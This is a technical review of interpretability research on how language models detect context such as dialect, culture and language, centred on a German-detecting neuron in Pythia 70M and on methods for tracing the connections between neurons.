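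Selecting neurons on text that a model has generated would probably favour late layers even more, since whatever determined the choice of words would be active throughout. This can't explain the Arabic result, though, because Elozeiri and colleagues selected their neurons on existing text. They used sentences translated into several dialects, which usefully keeps the subject the same. Place names wouldn't help such a test pick out a neuron like 704 in GPT-2 Small, which responds to both "London" and "colour", so it might not be selective enough to qualify.

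Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that dialect emerges close to the output and is not mainly an early surface cue like spelling, but their steering experiments suggest a more complicated picture. They calculated the average difference in the hidden state between a dialect and standard Arabic, then added it at a chosen layer. In Fanar, this worked best around layers 19 to 24, well before the selected neurons in layers 37 to 41. The selected neurons in the two models covered only 5% to 21% of this difference. Increasing their activations sometimes strengthened a dialect when the prompt was already in dialect, but couldn't produce one from a prompt in standard Arabic. Adding the whole difference worked with both kinds of prompt. Much of the information about dialect must therefore be outside these neurons, and Fanar can already use it by the middle layers.

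### Dialects, cultures and political styles

In the Arabic study, Elozeiri and colleagues also examined which varieties share neurons, comparing Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that dominates written text, with the dialects of six cities. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons two sets share by the number of distinct neurons across both sets. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 57 would have an overlap of 57/143, or 0.40.

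| Average overlap | ALLaM | Fanar |
|---|---|---|
| Between two dialects | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Between a dialect and Modern Standard Arabic | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The models seem to group the spoken Arabic dialects together and separate them from Modern Standard Arabic. Neuron 704 similarly responds to both British and Australian clues and mainly separates them from American ones. But Modern Standard Arabic also differs from the dialects in formality, so some of the selected neurons may distinguish formal from informal language rather than one region from another.

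The sets of neurons labeled for different styles can overlap so much that the labels are misleading. An earlier search for style neurons, in 2024, found a 95% overlap between the sets for two political styles. Whether the shared neurons are on or off doesn't distinguish the two styles, and these neurons may respond to politics in general.

Namazifard and Galke tried to separate culture neurons from language neurons. They selected language neurons using Wikipedia and culture neurons using material such as proverbs, survey answers and literature from six cultures, then subtracted the language neurons from the culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also neurons for the associated language. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing only these "pure" culture neurons had about 76.3% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons.

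The effect of removing these neurons suggests that they matter, but the 56.7% figure may overstate how separate culture is from language. Each set contains the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy on its own collection of texts. A neuron just inside the cutoff for culture and just outside it for language counts as purely cultural, although it responds to both. The culture texts also differ from Wikipedia in style and subject, so some "culture" neurons could be responding to proverbs or survey answers.

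### What carries over to small models?

The warnings about method apply to models of any size. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 70M, too, a neuron active in one kind of text might respond to single tokens, recognise the context, or help predict the next word. The entropy score is also easy to calculate for both models, since it only needs labelled text and recorded activations. It would be slightly easier to interpret than in Llama, because GPT-2 and Pythia don't have Llama's extra step of multiplying each neuron's activation by a second number before it reaches the residual stream. The score doesn't account for that number.

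The late profile differs even between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so it is a poor guide to GPT-2 Small, which has about a sixtieth of the parameters and was trained almost entirely on English text. Layer positions are also hard to compare between models of different depths. The last three layers of ALLaM are 9% of its layers, which corresponds to about one layer of GPT-2 Small or half a layer of Pythia 70M. A single layer in a six-layer model may have to do work that a larger model spreads over five or more.

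Gibson directly measured the input from the first layer's attention heads in GPT-2 Small, so finding few early language neurons in a larger model is not evidence against early context signals there. Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia 70M itself, so their results are a better guide to it than anything found in Llama or ALLaM. Their results support looking for its language neurons in the middle layers, but those layers begin after only two rounds of attention.

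## How do later neurons use a contextual feature?

The best-documented example of later layers using a contextual feature involves a German neuron in Pythia 70M, neuron 669 in layer 3 (L3N669). Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found that it helps the model predict German text by making common German tokens more likely and by enabling neurons in later layers to complete particular German phrases. They call such a phrase a contextual n-gram because the later neurons complete it only when the German neuron is active.

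L3N669 is in layer 3 of 6, which is not an early layer, so the example shows what a model can do with a context signal, but not that GPT-2 Small uses first-layer neurons like 704 in the same way. Only layers 4 and 5 come after L3N669, so the components that complete the phrases must be among those layers' 4,096 neurons and 16 attention heads.

### Finding the German neuron

Quirke and colleagues recorded 10,000 activations of every neuron on German text and 10,000 on English text, both from the European Parliament. They trained a probe on each neuron using 16,000 of these 20,000 values and tested it on the rest. L3N669 had the highest F1 of any neuron, 0.97.

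The probe used separate activations instead of averages over passages, so averaging can't have inflated this score. But the test compared German with English only, so a neuron that responds to several Germanic languages would also have scored well.

To test whether the model uses the neuron, they fixed its activation at its average value on English text. The loss on German text rose by over 10%, slightly more than the 8% increase Gurnee and colleagues found when they set the same model's French neuron to zero.

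### Separating direct and indirect effects

L3N669 can affect the next-token prediction both directly and indirectly. The vector it adds to the residual stream stays there until the final output step, where it has the direct effect of raising some tokens' scores and lowering others. The vector is also part of the input to layers 4 and 5, so it has an indirect effect by changing what those layers add to the stream.

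Quirke and colleagues measured each effect with two runs on the same text. For the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the output of every later component. They then ran it with the neuron ablated, but replaced the later components' outputs with the saved ones. Layers 4 and 5 therefore behaved as if the neuron were still working, so any rise in loss came from the direct route alone.

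To measure the indirect effect, they ran the model with the neuron ablated, saved the later outputs, and inserted these into a run in which the neuron worked normally.

In this invented example, only two tokens are possible. The correct one has a lead of 3 over the other, of which the neuron supplies 1 directly and 2 through later layers:

| Run | Neuron | Later layers | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
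| Normal | normal | normal | 3 | 0.05 |
| Direct effect | ablated | as in the normal run | 2 | 0.13 |
| Indirect effect | normal | as in the ablated run | 1 | 0.31 |
| Total effect | ablated | as in the ablated run | 0 | 0.69 |

Unlike the effects on the lead, the effects on the loss don't add up. Removing the direct effect raises the loss by 0.08 and removing the indirect effect raises it by 0.26, but removing both raises it by 0.64, so we can't treat the two increases as percentages of a whole. They do show whether each route matters, and both mattered a lot for L3N669 on ordinary German text.

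### What the neuron does directly

We can easily calculate the direct effect from the weights by taking the dot product of the neuron's output vector and the vector the model uses to score each token. If the result is positive, the neuron raises that token's score when it is active.

Quirke and colleagues did this for 188 tokens frequent in German but not in English, and 188 frequent in English but not in German. On average, the neuron strongly raised the German tokens' scores and left the English tokens' scores almost unchanged. The English tokens still become less likely, because the probabilities must sum to one. For example, adding 1 to a German token's score multiplies its odds against an English token whose score is unchanged by about 2.7.

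Raising the probability of German words throughout a German speech is useful but crude, because a word like "und" becomes more likely even where it makes no sense. To predict which German token comes next, the model has to combine the fact that the text is German with information about the last few words.

### German phrases that depend on the neuron

To find cases where the model does this, Quirke and colleagues searched German text for tokens that the model normally predicted well but predicted badly without L3N669. They looked for trigrams, sequences of three tokens, in which the first two tokens lead the model to predict the third. They kept only trigrams for which the neuron's indirect effect was larger than its direct effect.

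The model might have predicted a trigram's last token from the rest of the sentence instead of the two preceding tokens. To check this, the researchers placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. Such a string looks German but has no grammar or meaning, so if the model still completes the trigram, the two preceding tokens and the German context must be enough.

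In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on the resulting set of 189 trigrams, mostly through the indirect route. Doubling a loss squares the probability of the correct token, so a probability of 60% would fall to 36%.

Quirke and colleagues warn that they selected these trigrams for their dependence on the neuron, and they make no general claim about German n-grams. The set shows that contextual n-grams exist, but not how common they are. They also don't know whether the neuron takes part in other circuits. The rise of over 10% on ordinary German text is a better guide to how much the model relies on the neuron overall.

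There is also probably no single later neuron for each trigram. The paper's abstract describes later neurons that recognise and continue German n-grams, but the paper notes that the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons. Several neurons in layers 4 and 5 presumably handle each phrase together, as with "social security".

### How a neuron can require both signals

A later neuron with a negative enough bias can respond to a phrase only when it appears in German text. For example, the tokens "die in" often come before "der" in German, as in "Menschen, die in der Stadt wohnen" ("people who live in the city"), but are more likely to come before "the" in English, as in "people who die in the city".

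Suppose a neuron in layer 5 promotes "der". The tokens "die in" add 2 to its pre-activation, an active German neuron adds 1.5, and its bias is −2.5. An unrelated English phrase also adds 1.6, because the two phrases share neurons in an earlier layer. All of these numbers are invented, and for simplicity the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero:

| Text | From the phrase | From the German neuron | Pre-activation | Activation |
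|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, "die in" | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| English, "die in" | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| German, some other phrase | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| English, the unrelated phrase | 1.6 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

Neither signal is enough by itself to activate the later neuron. The German neuron works as a gate, since the phrase can have an effect only when the German neuron is active. If we ablate the German neuron in German text, the first row becomes the same as the second, and the later neuron stops promoting "der" even though "die in" is still there. An ablation would therefore show a large indirect effect on this phrase.

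### The order of learning

The saved checkpoints of Pythia make it possible to see when each part of this circuit formed. EleutherAI saved the model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Counting from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512 and checkpoint 30 is step 20,000:

| Checkpoint | Step | What Quirke and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
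| About 10 | 512 | The model learns almost all the trigrams, and many German neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating it raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | Its F1 reaches 0.97, and the trigrams have barely begun to depend on it |
| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating it raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

The model learned to complete the phrases and to detect German within the first few percent of training, but took most of the remaining training to connect the two. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning a circuit made of parts that already existed. The workshop abstract of *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* used the term "hierarchical feature" and described the context neuron as forming gradually. The neuron's F1 score rose quickly at first and then kept improving until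 checkpoint 30, which fits both early detection and gradual formation.

The gradual growth contradicts a simple version of an idea proposed by other researchers. They suggest that a model gains each ability in a short burst, and that progress looks smooth because many small bursts add up. Parts of the German circuit did appear in a burst, but connecting them took much longer.

Selection could exaggerate this growth, because Quirke and colleagues apparently chose trigrams that depended on the neuron in the finished model. Such trigrams would tend to depend less on it at earlier checkpoints, even if the model's overall reliance on the neuron had fluctuated without growing. But the loss on ordinary German text doesn't involve this selection, and the effect of ablation on it also grew, from 0.4% to over 10%.

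### Did the learning-rate schedule cause the burst?

The model learned most of its general abilities in English and German around checkpoint 10, along with the trigrams. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to the learning-rate warm-up, during which each training step changes the weights a little more than the last. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Read Out* that Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, so checkpoint 10 falls about a third of the way through.

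He and colleagues tested how warm-up affects the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. In larger Pythia models, this matrix changes most between steps 512 and 1,600. They trained small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up in one of them didn't change when the matrix's typical features peaked, but a higher learning rate for the matrix alone made them peak earlier. This is some evidence that the length of warm-up isn't the main cause, but they ran each version only once and didn't study German neurons.

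Their results also make it harder to date the two halves of the German circuit. During training of Pythia 1B and 6.9B, a probe could detect from the hidden state whether a subject was singular or plural before the model used this information correctly in its outputs. Quirke and colleagues used a probe to date the German neuron but used the model's output to date the trigrams. Pythia 70M may therefore have recognised some trigrams internally before checkpoint 10, so the two halves may not have formed at quite the same time.

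### The German neurons that disappeared

L3N669 was one of 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's total, that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training. Most peaked around checkpoint 10 and had largely lost their selectivity by checkpoint 15 (step 5,000). Quirke and colleagues ablated the 229 neurons one at a time, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language at any sampled checkpoint.

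This doesn't prove that the lost neurons were useless as a group, because they may have been redundant with one another. We would need to ablate them all together at checkpoint 10 to find out.

They may also have had no function. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) probed the layers of BLOOM-560M, a larger multilingual model, for the language of the text. At step 1,000, they could identify the language easily from every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers, but they could still identify the language well from the last layers. If language is an especially prominent signal early in training, many neurons in Pythia could respond to it simply because it is a large part of their input.

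Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that BLOOM gradually replaces language-specific representations with shared ones to save space. This explanation is less convincing for Pythia 70M. The decline in BLOOM came after step 100,000, whereas most of Pythia's German neurons had disappeared by step 5,000. Pythia was also trained mainly on English, so representations shared between languages would have been less useful.

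A general reorganisation of the model fits the timing better. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed learned directions in the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B through training. In the 160M model, most of these directions turned sharply around step 1,000, ending nearly perpendicular to their earlier orientations. If Pythia 70M went through a similar change, a neuron whose input weights had matched the old German direction would no longer have detected German unless its weights changed too.

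Quirke and colleagues compare the lost neurons to ones that earlier researchers found in image classifiers. Those neurons responded to a single class of image early in training and then stopped, and their importance also rose and fell. In Pythia, however, a few German neurons survived and became more important, so the others can't have disappeared simply because detecting German was no longer useful.

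### Why did the model connect the two parts?

The model's loss on the trigrams fell sharply around checkpoint 10 and then improved only slightly. The dependence on L3N669 therefore grew without making the model noticeably better at predicting the trigrams. It's not obvious why training would make these predictions rely on an additional neuron when doing so brings no visible benefit.

Quirke and colleagues conjecture that the gate reduces interference between phrases that share neurons. Without it, an unrelated English phrase can partly activate the neurons for a German one, and later layers receive a false signal. The gate prevents this by keeping those neurons inactive in English.

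The invented neuron for "die in" shows how this could happen without affecting German predictions. Suppose that during training its bias becomes more negative while its connection to the German neuron becomes stronger by the same amount:

| Stage of training | Bias | Added by the German neuron | "die in" in German | The same, with the German neuron ablated | Unrelated phrase in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
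| Early | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Middle | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Late | −2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns give the neuron's activation. It stays at 1 for the German phrase, so the loss on the trigram doesn't change, while ablation does more and more damage. The only improvement is in the last column, where the false activation in English disappears. Even a large set of German trigrams would not reveal this benefit.

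If the conjecture is right, the benefit should appear as a slightly lower loss on English and other non-German text, so the lack of improvement on the trigrams is not surprising. The lower loss would be hard to attribute to the gate, because the loss on English falls for many other reasons during training. The gate also does not reduce interference within German. An unrelated German phrase that adds 1.6 would still give the neuron an activation of 0.6 at every stage.

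### Could the connection form without a benefit?

Later work has found other models that keep changing internally after their behaviour has settled. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M. The median accuracy of the 410M models was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. Yet the number of neurons needed to control the choice of verb generally fell, and none of the models had the same three leading attention heads at both points.

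In Pythia 1B, many of the important neurons stayed the same while their connections changed. At step 18,000, Yao and colleagues identified 21 neurons at the subject of the sentence, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. These neurons acted mainly through a head in layer 15 early in training, and later mainly through one in layer 13. This resembles L3N669, which also stayed in place while later layers came to depend on it. Yao and colleagues don't know why the change happens, but they suggest that the early circuit may act as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one.

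Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a similar mismatch in OLMo-1B. The model's accuracy on agreement mostly stopped improving after about 33 billion tokens of training, but its middle-layer activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured reliance on neurons more directly. For each of 169 elements of Python, such as a loop or a built-in function, he found the 5% of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that responded most strongly. For 16 of these elements, he could test how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar largely determines. The loss on these tokens stopped falling within the first 4% of training. But over all of training, the extra damage from removing the current set of neurons instead of a random set grew from 0.06 to 0.40.

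The German circuit shows the same combination of more reliance and no better predictions. But L3N669 detected German throughout training, whereas the membership of Wilam's sets kept changing. The set from 4% of the way through training had lost so much importance by the end that he couldn't distinguish the effect of removing it from that of removing a random set.

Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job equally well, and the randomness of training moves the model from one set to another. The German connection could have formed this way without any benefit. However, random movement alone doesn't explain why dependence on one neuron would increase over most of training, so the interference conjecture is still worth testing.

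### How phrase prediction develops across models

The early appearance of the trigrams fits a general pattern. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 model checkpoints with simple statistics of the training text. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and some were not transformers.

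In every model, the predictions first came to resemble overall word frequencies, then the frequencies of words given the previous word, and then those given two, three and four previous words. The pattern then began to stabilise. The trigrams belong to a later stage than L3N669's direct effect, which resembles the first stage applied to one language, since it raises common German tokens whatever the preceding words are.

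Michaelov and colleagues also found that predictions were related to the meaning of the wider context from early in training, even after allowing for word frequencies and short phrases. So models do not always learn phrases before context. Similarly, the model in the German case detected German early, and only the connection formed late.

Smaller models also stayed closer to simple word frequencies than larger ones. Contextual n-grams may therefore be especially useful in a model as small as Pythia 70M, where two preceding tokens and a language signal are a low-compute substitute for a fuller understanding of the sentence. But Michaelov and colleagues tested only English words and measured predictions, which can't show a growing dependence like the one on L3N669.

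In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for a small subset of a model's parameters that predicts the next token from the current one alone when almost all the other parameters are set to zero. They found such subsets in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and several larger models. The first MLP block contained more of the subset's parameters than any other layer.

In Pythia 1B, these subsets reproduced bigram predictions best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's own predictions had most resembled those of a bigram table. They were still present at the end of training but were less compact. The correlation between the predictions of a 500,000-parameter subset and true bigram predictions fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these parameters for subtler predictions.

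We'd expect this if simple phrase detectors generally came to depend on context. A detector that depends on a context signal doesn't work without it, so the subset would need extra parameters to replace the signal. But other kinds of reuse would have the same effect, so this is only weak evidence for gating outside the German circuit.

### Testing the interference conjecture

The most direct test would be to run Pythia 70M on English text with L3N669 held at its mean activation on German text, which would open the gate in the wrong language. We would measure only the indirect effect, to exclude the neuron's direct boost to German tokens. If the gate prevents interference, opening it should make the model worse at predicting English, and the damage should grow over training along with the trigrams' dependence on the neuron. In the invented example, opening the gate late in training would bring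 back the false activation of 0.6 that the English phrase caused early on.

A positive result would still leave two explanations. The gate might separate different uses of the same tokens, such as "die in" in German and English, or it might stop unrelated phrases from activating shared neurons, as Quirke and colleagues propose. To tell these apart, we could compare German trigrams whose first two tokens also occur together in English with those whose first two tokens never do. The second group should hardly depend on L3N669 if the gate only resolves ambiguity, but both groups should depend on it if the gate reduces interference.

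Training models that differ only in the number of neurons per layer would also help. In a wider model, fewer phrases have to share neurons, so its trigrams should depend less on a context neuron. Existing comparisons between small and large models suggest the same. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models have more neurons that respond to only a handful of tokens. The much smaller ablation effect that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia 6.9B is also consistent with this, but redundancy could explain it equally well.

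In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found many language-specific neurons throughout the model, but no single neuron that controlled the output language. A fair test in a larger model would have to ablate all the neurons for a language together, then measure how much of the damage to the model's predictions of that language's trigrams passes through later layers.

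## Can the paths from early to later neurons be traced?

Quirke and colleagues showed by ablation that later layers of Pythia 70M depend on a German neuron, but they didn't identify a later neuron for each phrase. We can calculate the connection between any two neurons from a model's weights, and researchers have done this throughout GPT-2 Small. However, no one appears to have traced a path from a first-layer dialect, style or subject neuron to a later neuron with a known role.

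### How to measure a connection

Suppose an earlier neuron has activation a and output vector v, and a later neuron has input weights w. At a given position, the earlier neuron adds

a × (v · w) / Z

to the later neuron's pre-activation. The dot product v · w depends only on the weights. If it is positive, the earlier neuron pushes the later one up, and if it is near zero, the two are hardly connected. Z is the number by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream. (Normalisation also subtracts the stream's mean, but we can allow for this exactly by subtracting the mean of each output vector beforehand.)

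The later neuron's pre-activation is the sum of these contributions from all earlier neurons, plus similar terms for attention heads and embeddings, plus a bias. In this invented example, a neuron in layer 5 makes "behaviour" more likely than "behavior" at the end of "The mayor of London praised the players'". Z is 2:

| Source | v · w | Activation | Adds in British text | Adds in American text |
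|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 704 | 3 | 1 in British text, 0 in American | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neuron for plural possessives | 2 | 1.5 in both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated neuron | −1 | 0.4 in both | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bias | | | −2 | −2 |
| **Pre-activation** | | | **1.0** | **−0.5** |

The layer-5 neuron is active only if the text is British and the current word is a plural possessive.

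Z depends on everything in the stream, so it varies from token to token. If Z were 4 instead of 2, every contribution would halve and the pre-activation in British text would be −0.5, even though the connections stayed the same. The weights therefore show how strongly two neurons are connected, but not whether the later one will be active.

Some connections will also look strong by chance. GPT-2 Small has 33,792 neurons after the first layer. If their input weights pointed in random directions, their cosine similarities with neuron 704's output vector would typically be about 0.04, but the largest would be about 0.15. A similarity of 0.15 would therefore not be evidence of a meaningful connection.

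### Signals that pass through attention

The formula above covers only the path that stays at one position. This path should matter for context neurons because they can be active over long stretches of text. For example, neuron 704 may well be active at the token where the model predicts either "behaviour" or "behavior".

Attention heads can also copy neuron 704's output from earlier positions. We measure such a path by multiplying v by the head's weights, taking the dot product with w, and multiplying the result by the attention weight on the earlier position. Gibson used the same kind of calculation to trace paths from words to first-layer neurons. The head has its own normalisation step, so we now divide by two scales.

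The number of paths grows quickly. Neuron 704 connects to a neuron in layer 3 by one direct path, 36 paths through one head, 432 through two and 1,728 through three. These counts exclude paths through the neurons of layers 1 and 2, and the many earlier positions from which each head can copy.

Researchers usually simplify the problem by running the model on a text and treating its attention weights as fixed. This misses any effect the earlier neuron has on those weights. For example, if British text made a later head attend more to place names, the calculation would not count any of that change as an effect of neuron 704.

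### How many inputs does a neuron need?

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested whether a few inputs are enough to reproduce a neuron's activation. They studied all four sizes of GPT-2 and a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each neuron, they scored every earlier neuron and every coordinate of the attention output by

(v · w)² × variance of (a / Z)

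The score uses the variance because an input that never changes has the same effect as a bias. They kept the inputs with the highest scores, along with the token and position embeddings, and replaced each of the others with its average value. They then compared the neuron's new pre-activation with the real one on text they hadn't used to compute the scores.

With 10% of the inputs, the new pre-activation was strongly correlated with the original in every model. With 5%, it still separated tokens on which the neuron was active from the rest with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. Randomly chosen inputs did much worse. In the middle layers, keeping a random 25% of the inputs gave an AUC of only about 0.7 to 0.86.

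A neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small has 18,432 neurons in earlier layers and 5,376 attention coordinates as possible inputs, so even 5% is about 1,200 inputs. Far fewer matter on any one token, because most neurons are inactive. When Knittel and Pfister also silenced all but the most active 5% of neurons in each earlier layer, the results hardly changed.

They also applied the restriction to every neuron in the model at once, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. GPT-2 Small's predictions stayed close to the originals at moderate sparsity. The advantage over keeping the inputs that vary most began to shrink between 10% and 5%.

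For GPT-2 Small, ranking inputs by the dot product alone worked nearly as well as ranking them by the full score, so we could make a useful shortlist of the neurons connected to neuron 704 without running the model.

But the full score is poorly suited to rare contexts. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 on half of all tokens, and another has the same activation on only 1%. Their variances are 1 and about 0.04, so with equal dot products the second neuron's score is about 1/25 of the first's. A neuron for motor racing could therefore be left out of the selected inputs even if it is essential in articles about motor racing, and leaving it out would barely change results averaged over all kinds of text.

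Knittel and Pfister found that neurons depend disproportionately on the layers just before their own. A first-layer neuron's strongest connections may therefore be to neurons in layers 1 and 2, and tracing its signal to the output could take several steps.

The first layer was an exception. Its neurons needed as little as 1% of the possible inputs, because the token and position embeddings mostly determined their pre-activations and attention had little influence. This seems to conflict with Gibson's finding that some of these neurons get information about the kind of text from attention. But the results are averages over the whole layer, so they could easily hide different behavior in the 5% of neurons in Gibson's catalogue.

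The experiment shows that the selected inputs are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Knittel and Pfister mapped connections between neurons but didn't examine what any of the connected neurons respond to.

### Groups of neurons that matter together

Shilov and colleagues found their groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by starting from the model's predictions instead of the connections. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied every neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. This estimates how much the prediction depends on the neuron. They kept the five neurons with the largest estimates in each layer.

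They then built a graph of the neurons, connecting two neurons if both made the top five on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the graph into groups of neurons, which they call communities.

On new prompts, they set different neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are unchanged. If the model was certain of the next token and the ablation cuts its probability to a half, the divergence is about 0.69. A group explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

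| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | the group | at least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | all the others in those layers | at most 0.2 |
| The layers matter | all of them, including the group | at least 0.7 |

(The last two tests spare a few "always on" neurons, which affect the predictions on more than 20% of prompts.)

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers between layers 2 and 14, makes the model predict words that start with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

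Removing everything except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, so it did less damage than removing only the six. Perhaps the other neurons in those layers promote words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

Another group detects the plural ending "-s" and has nine neurons, spread from the first layer (layer 0) to layer 6. After "Finally, some NGOs", the model's top prediction was "are". Without these neurons, it was "leaders", as if "NGOs" had been singular.

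This group is the study's closest example of a path from early neurons to later ones, but the tests show only that all nine neurons contribute to the same predictions, not that those in layer 0 affect those in layer 6. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may carry out successive steps, while in others each neuron may just add to the same direction in the residual stream. Multiplying the output vectors of the layer-0 neurons by the input weights of the later ones would help determine which is the case here.

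### Why removing one neuron may change little

Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 subsets of the "an" group on 100 prompts. With every member present, the mean divergence was 0.06. Removing any one member left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though the neuron from layer 14 on its own reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Removing this neuron and the one from layer 5 raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

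They call this "redundant voting". For example, suppose that words starting with a consonant begin with a lead of 3 in score, and that each of the six neurons adds 1.5 to the score of words starting with a vowel. To keep it simple, suppose the model chooses between just one word of each kind:

| Neurons present | Lead of the vowel word | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
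| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0 | −3 | 5% |

All six neurons contribute equally in this invented example, but removing one hardly changes the probability because the lead in score is so large. If several neurons in GPT-2 Small push towards British spelling, removing neuron 704 alone could also have little effect on the probability. An experiment on neuron 704 should therefore measure the difference in score between "behaviour" and "behavior" as well as their probabilities.

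Most of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found have little to do with context. They used a language model to classify 5,281 groups. Of these, 42.3% complete common phrases and 19.5% make particular tokens less likely. Only 9.0% relate to a topic, such as football or abstract algebra, and these groups account for 3.0% of the explained prompts. The classification instructions give the choice between "-ise" and "-ize" as an example of one category, so a group for this spelling may exist, but the paper doesn't describe one. For now, the study is relevant to dialect and style only by analogy.

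The method would also miss part of any path from a context neuron, because it examines neurons only at the last token. If an attention head copied a dialect signal from ten tokens earlier, the method would not count the neuron that produced the signal there.

### Models trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose connections are easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

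For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit of nine connections closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first layer signals that there is a quotation mark, and another signals whether it is single or double. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

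This is a complete path from named first-layer neurons to the output, but the neurons respond to a token rather than a context. A different circuit, which controls whether the model closes one list or two nested ones, is more like Gibson's mechanism. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text so far, and the average is higher inside nested lists. Whether a head in layer 4 promotes a double closing bracket depends on this average.

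The circuit correctly predicted two of the model's mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can make the model close a simple list with two brackets. In a very long nested list, the average becomes so diluted that the model writes only one closing bracket. Gibson's averaging heads should have similar weaknesses.

The layer-2 head's output changes the layer-4 head's query, and therefore its attention weights. Methods that treat attention weights as fixed would miss this connection. If the later layers of GPT-2 Small use dialect in the same way, the usual calculation would miss that too.

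It is unclear how much these circuits reveal about ordinary models, because training with so few connections might lead a model to different solutions. Gao and colleagues began to test this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. No one appears to have done this for GPT-2 Small. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and a model trained only on Python can't be used to study dialect.

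### Circuits made of learned features

Researchers can also keep an ordinary model and trace connections between learned features instead of neurons. Many now use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and predict an MLP block's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones, which usually makes the circuits shorter.

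Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, came closest to linking early and late contextual features. They trained small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then trained transcoders on the models' activations. To measure the connection between two features, they passed the earlier feature's output vector through the layers between them, holding attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed, and multiplied the result by the later feature's input weights. The basic calculation is the same for two neurons.

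In the last layers, they found a few features for each language that were active on between 50% and 100% of its tokens. The tokens where these features were inactive were mostly at the start of a text, where the language was still ambiguous. In the example they show, the features depend linearly on early-layer features and the token embeddings. Switching off one language's late features and adding those of another made words in the second language rank much higher, though getting the right word usually took further changes.

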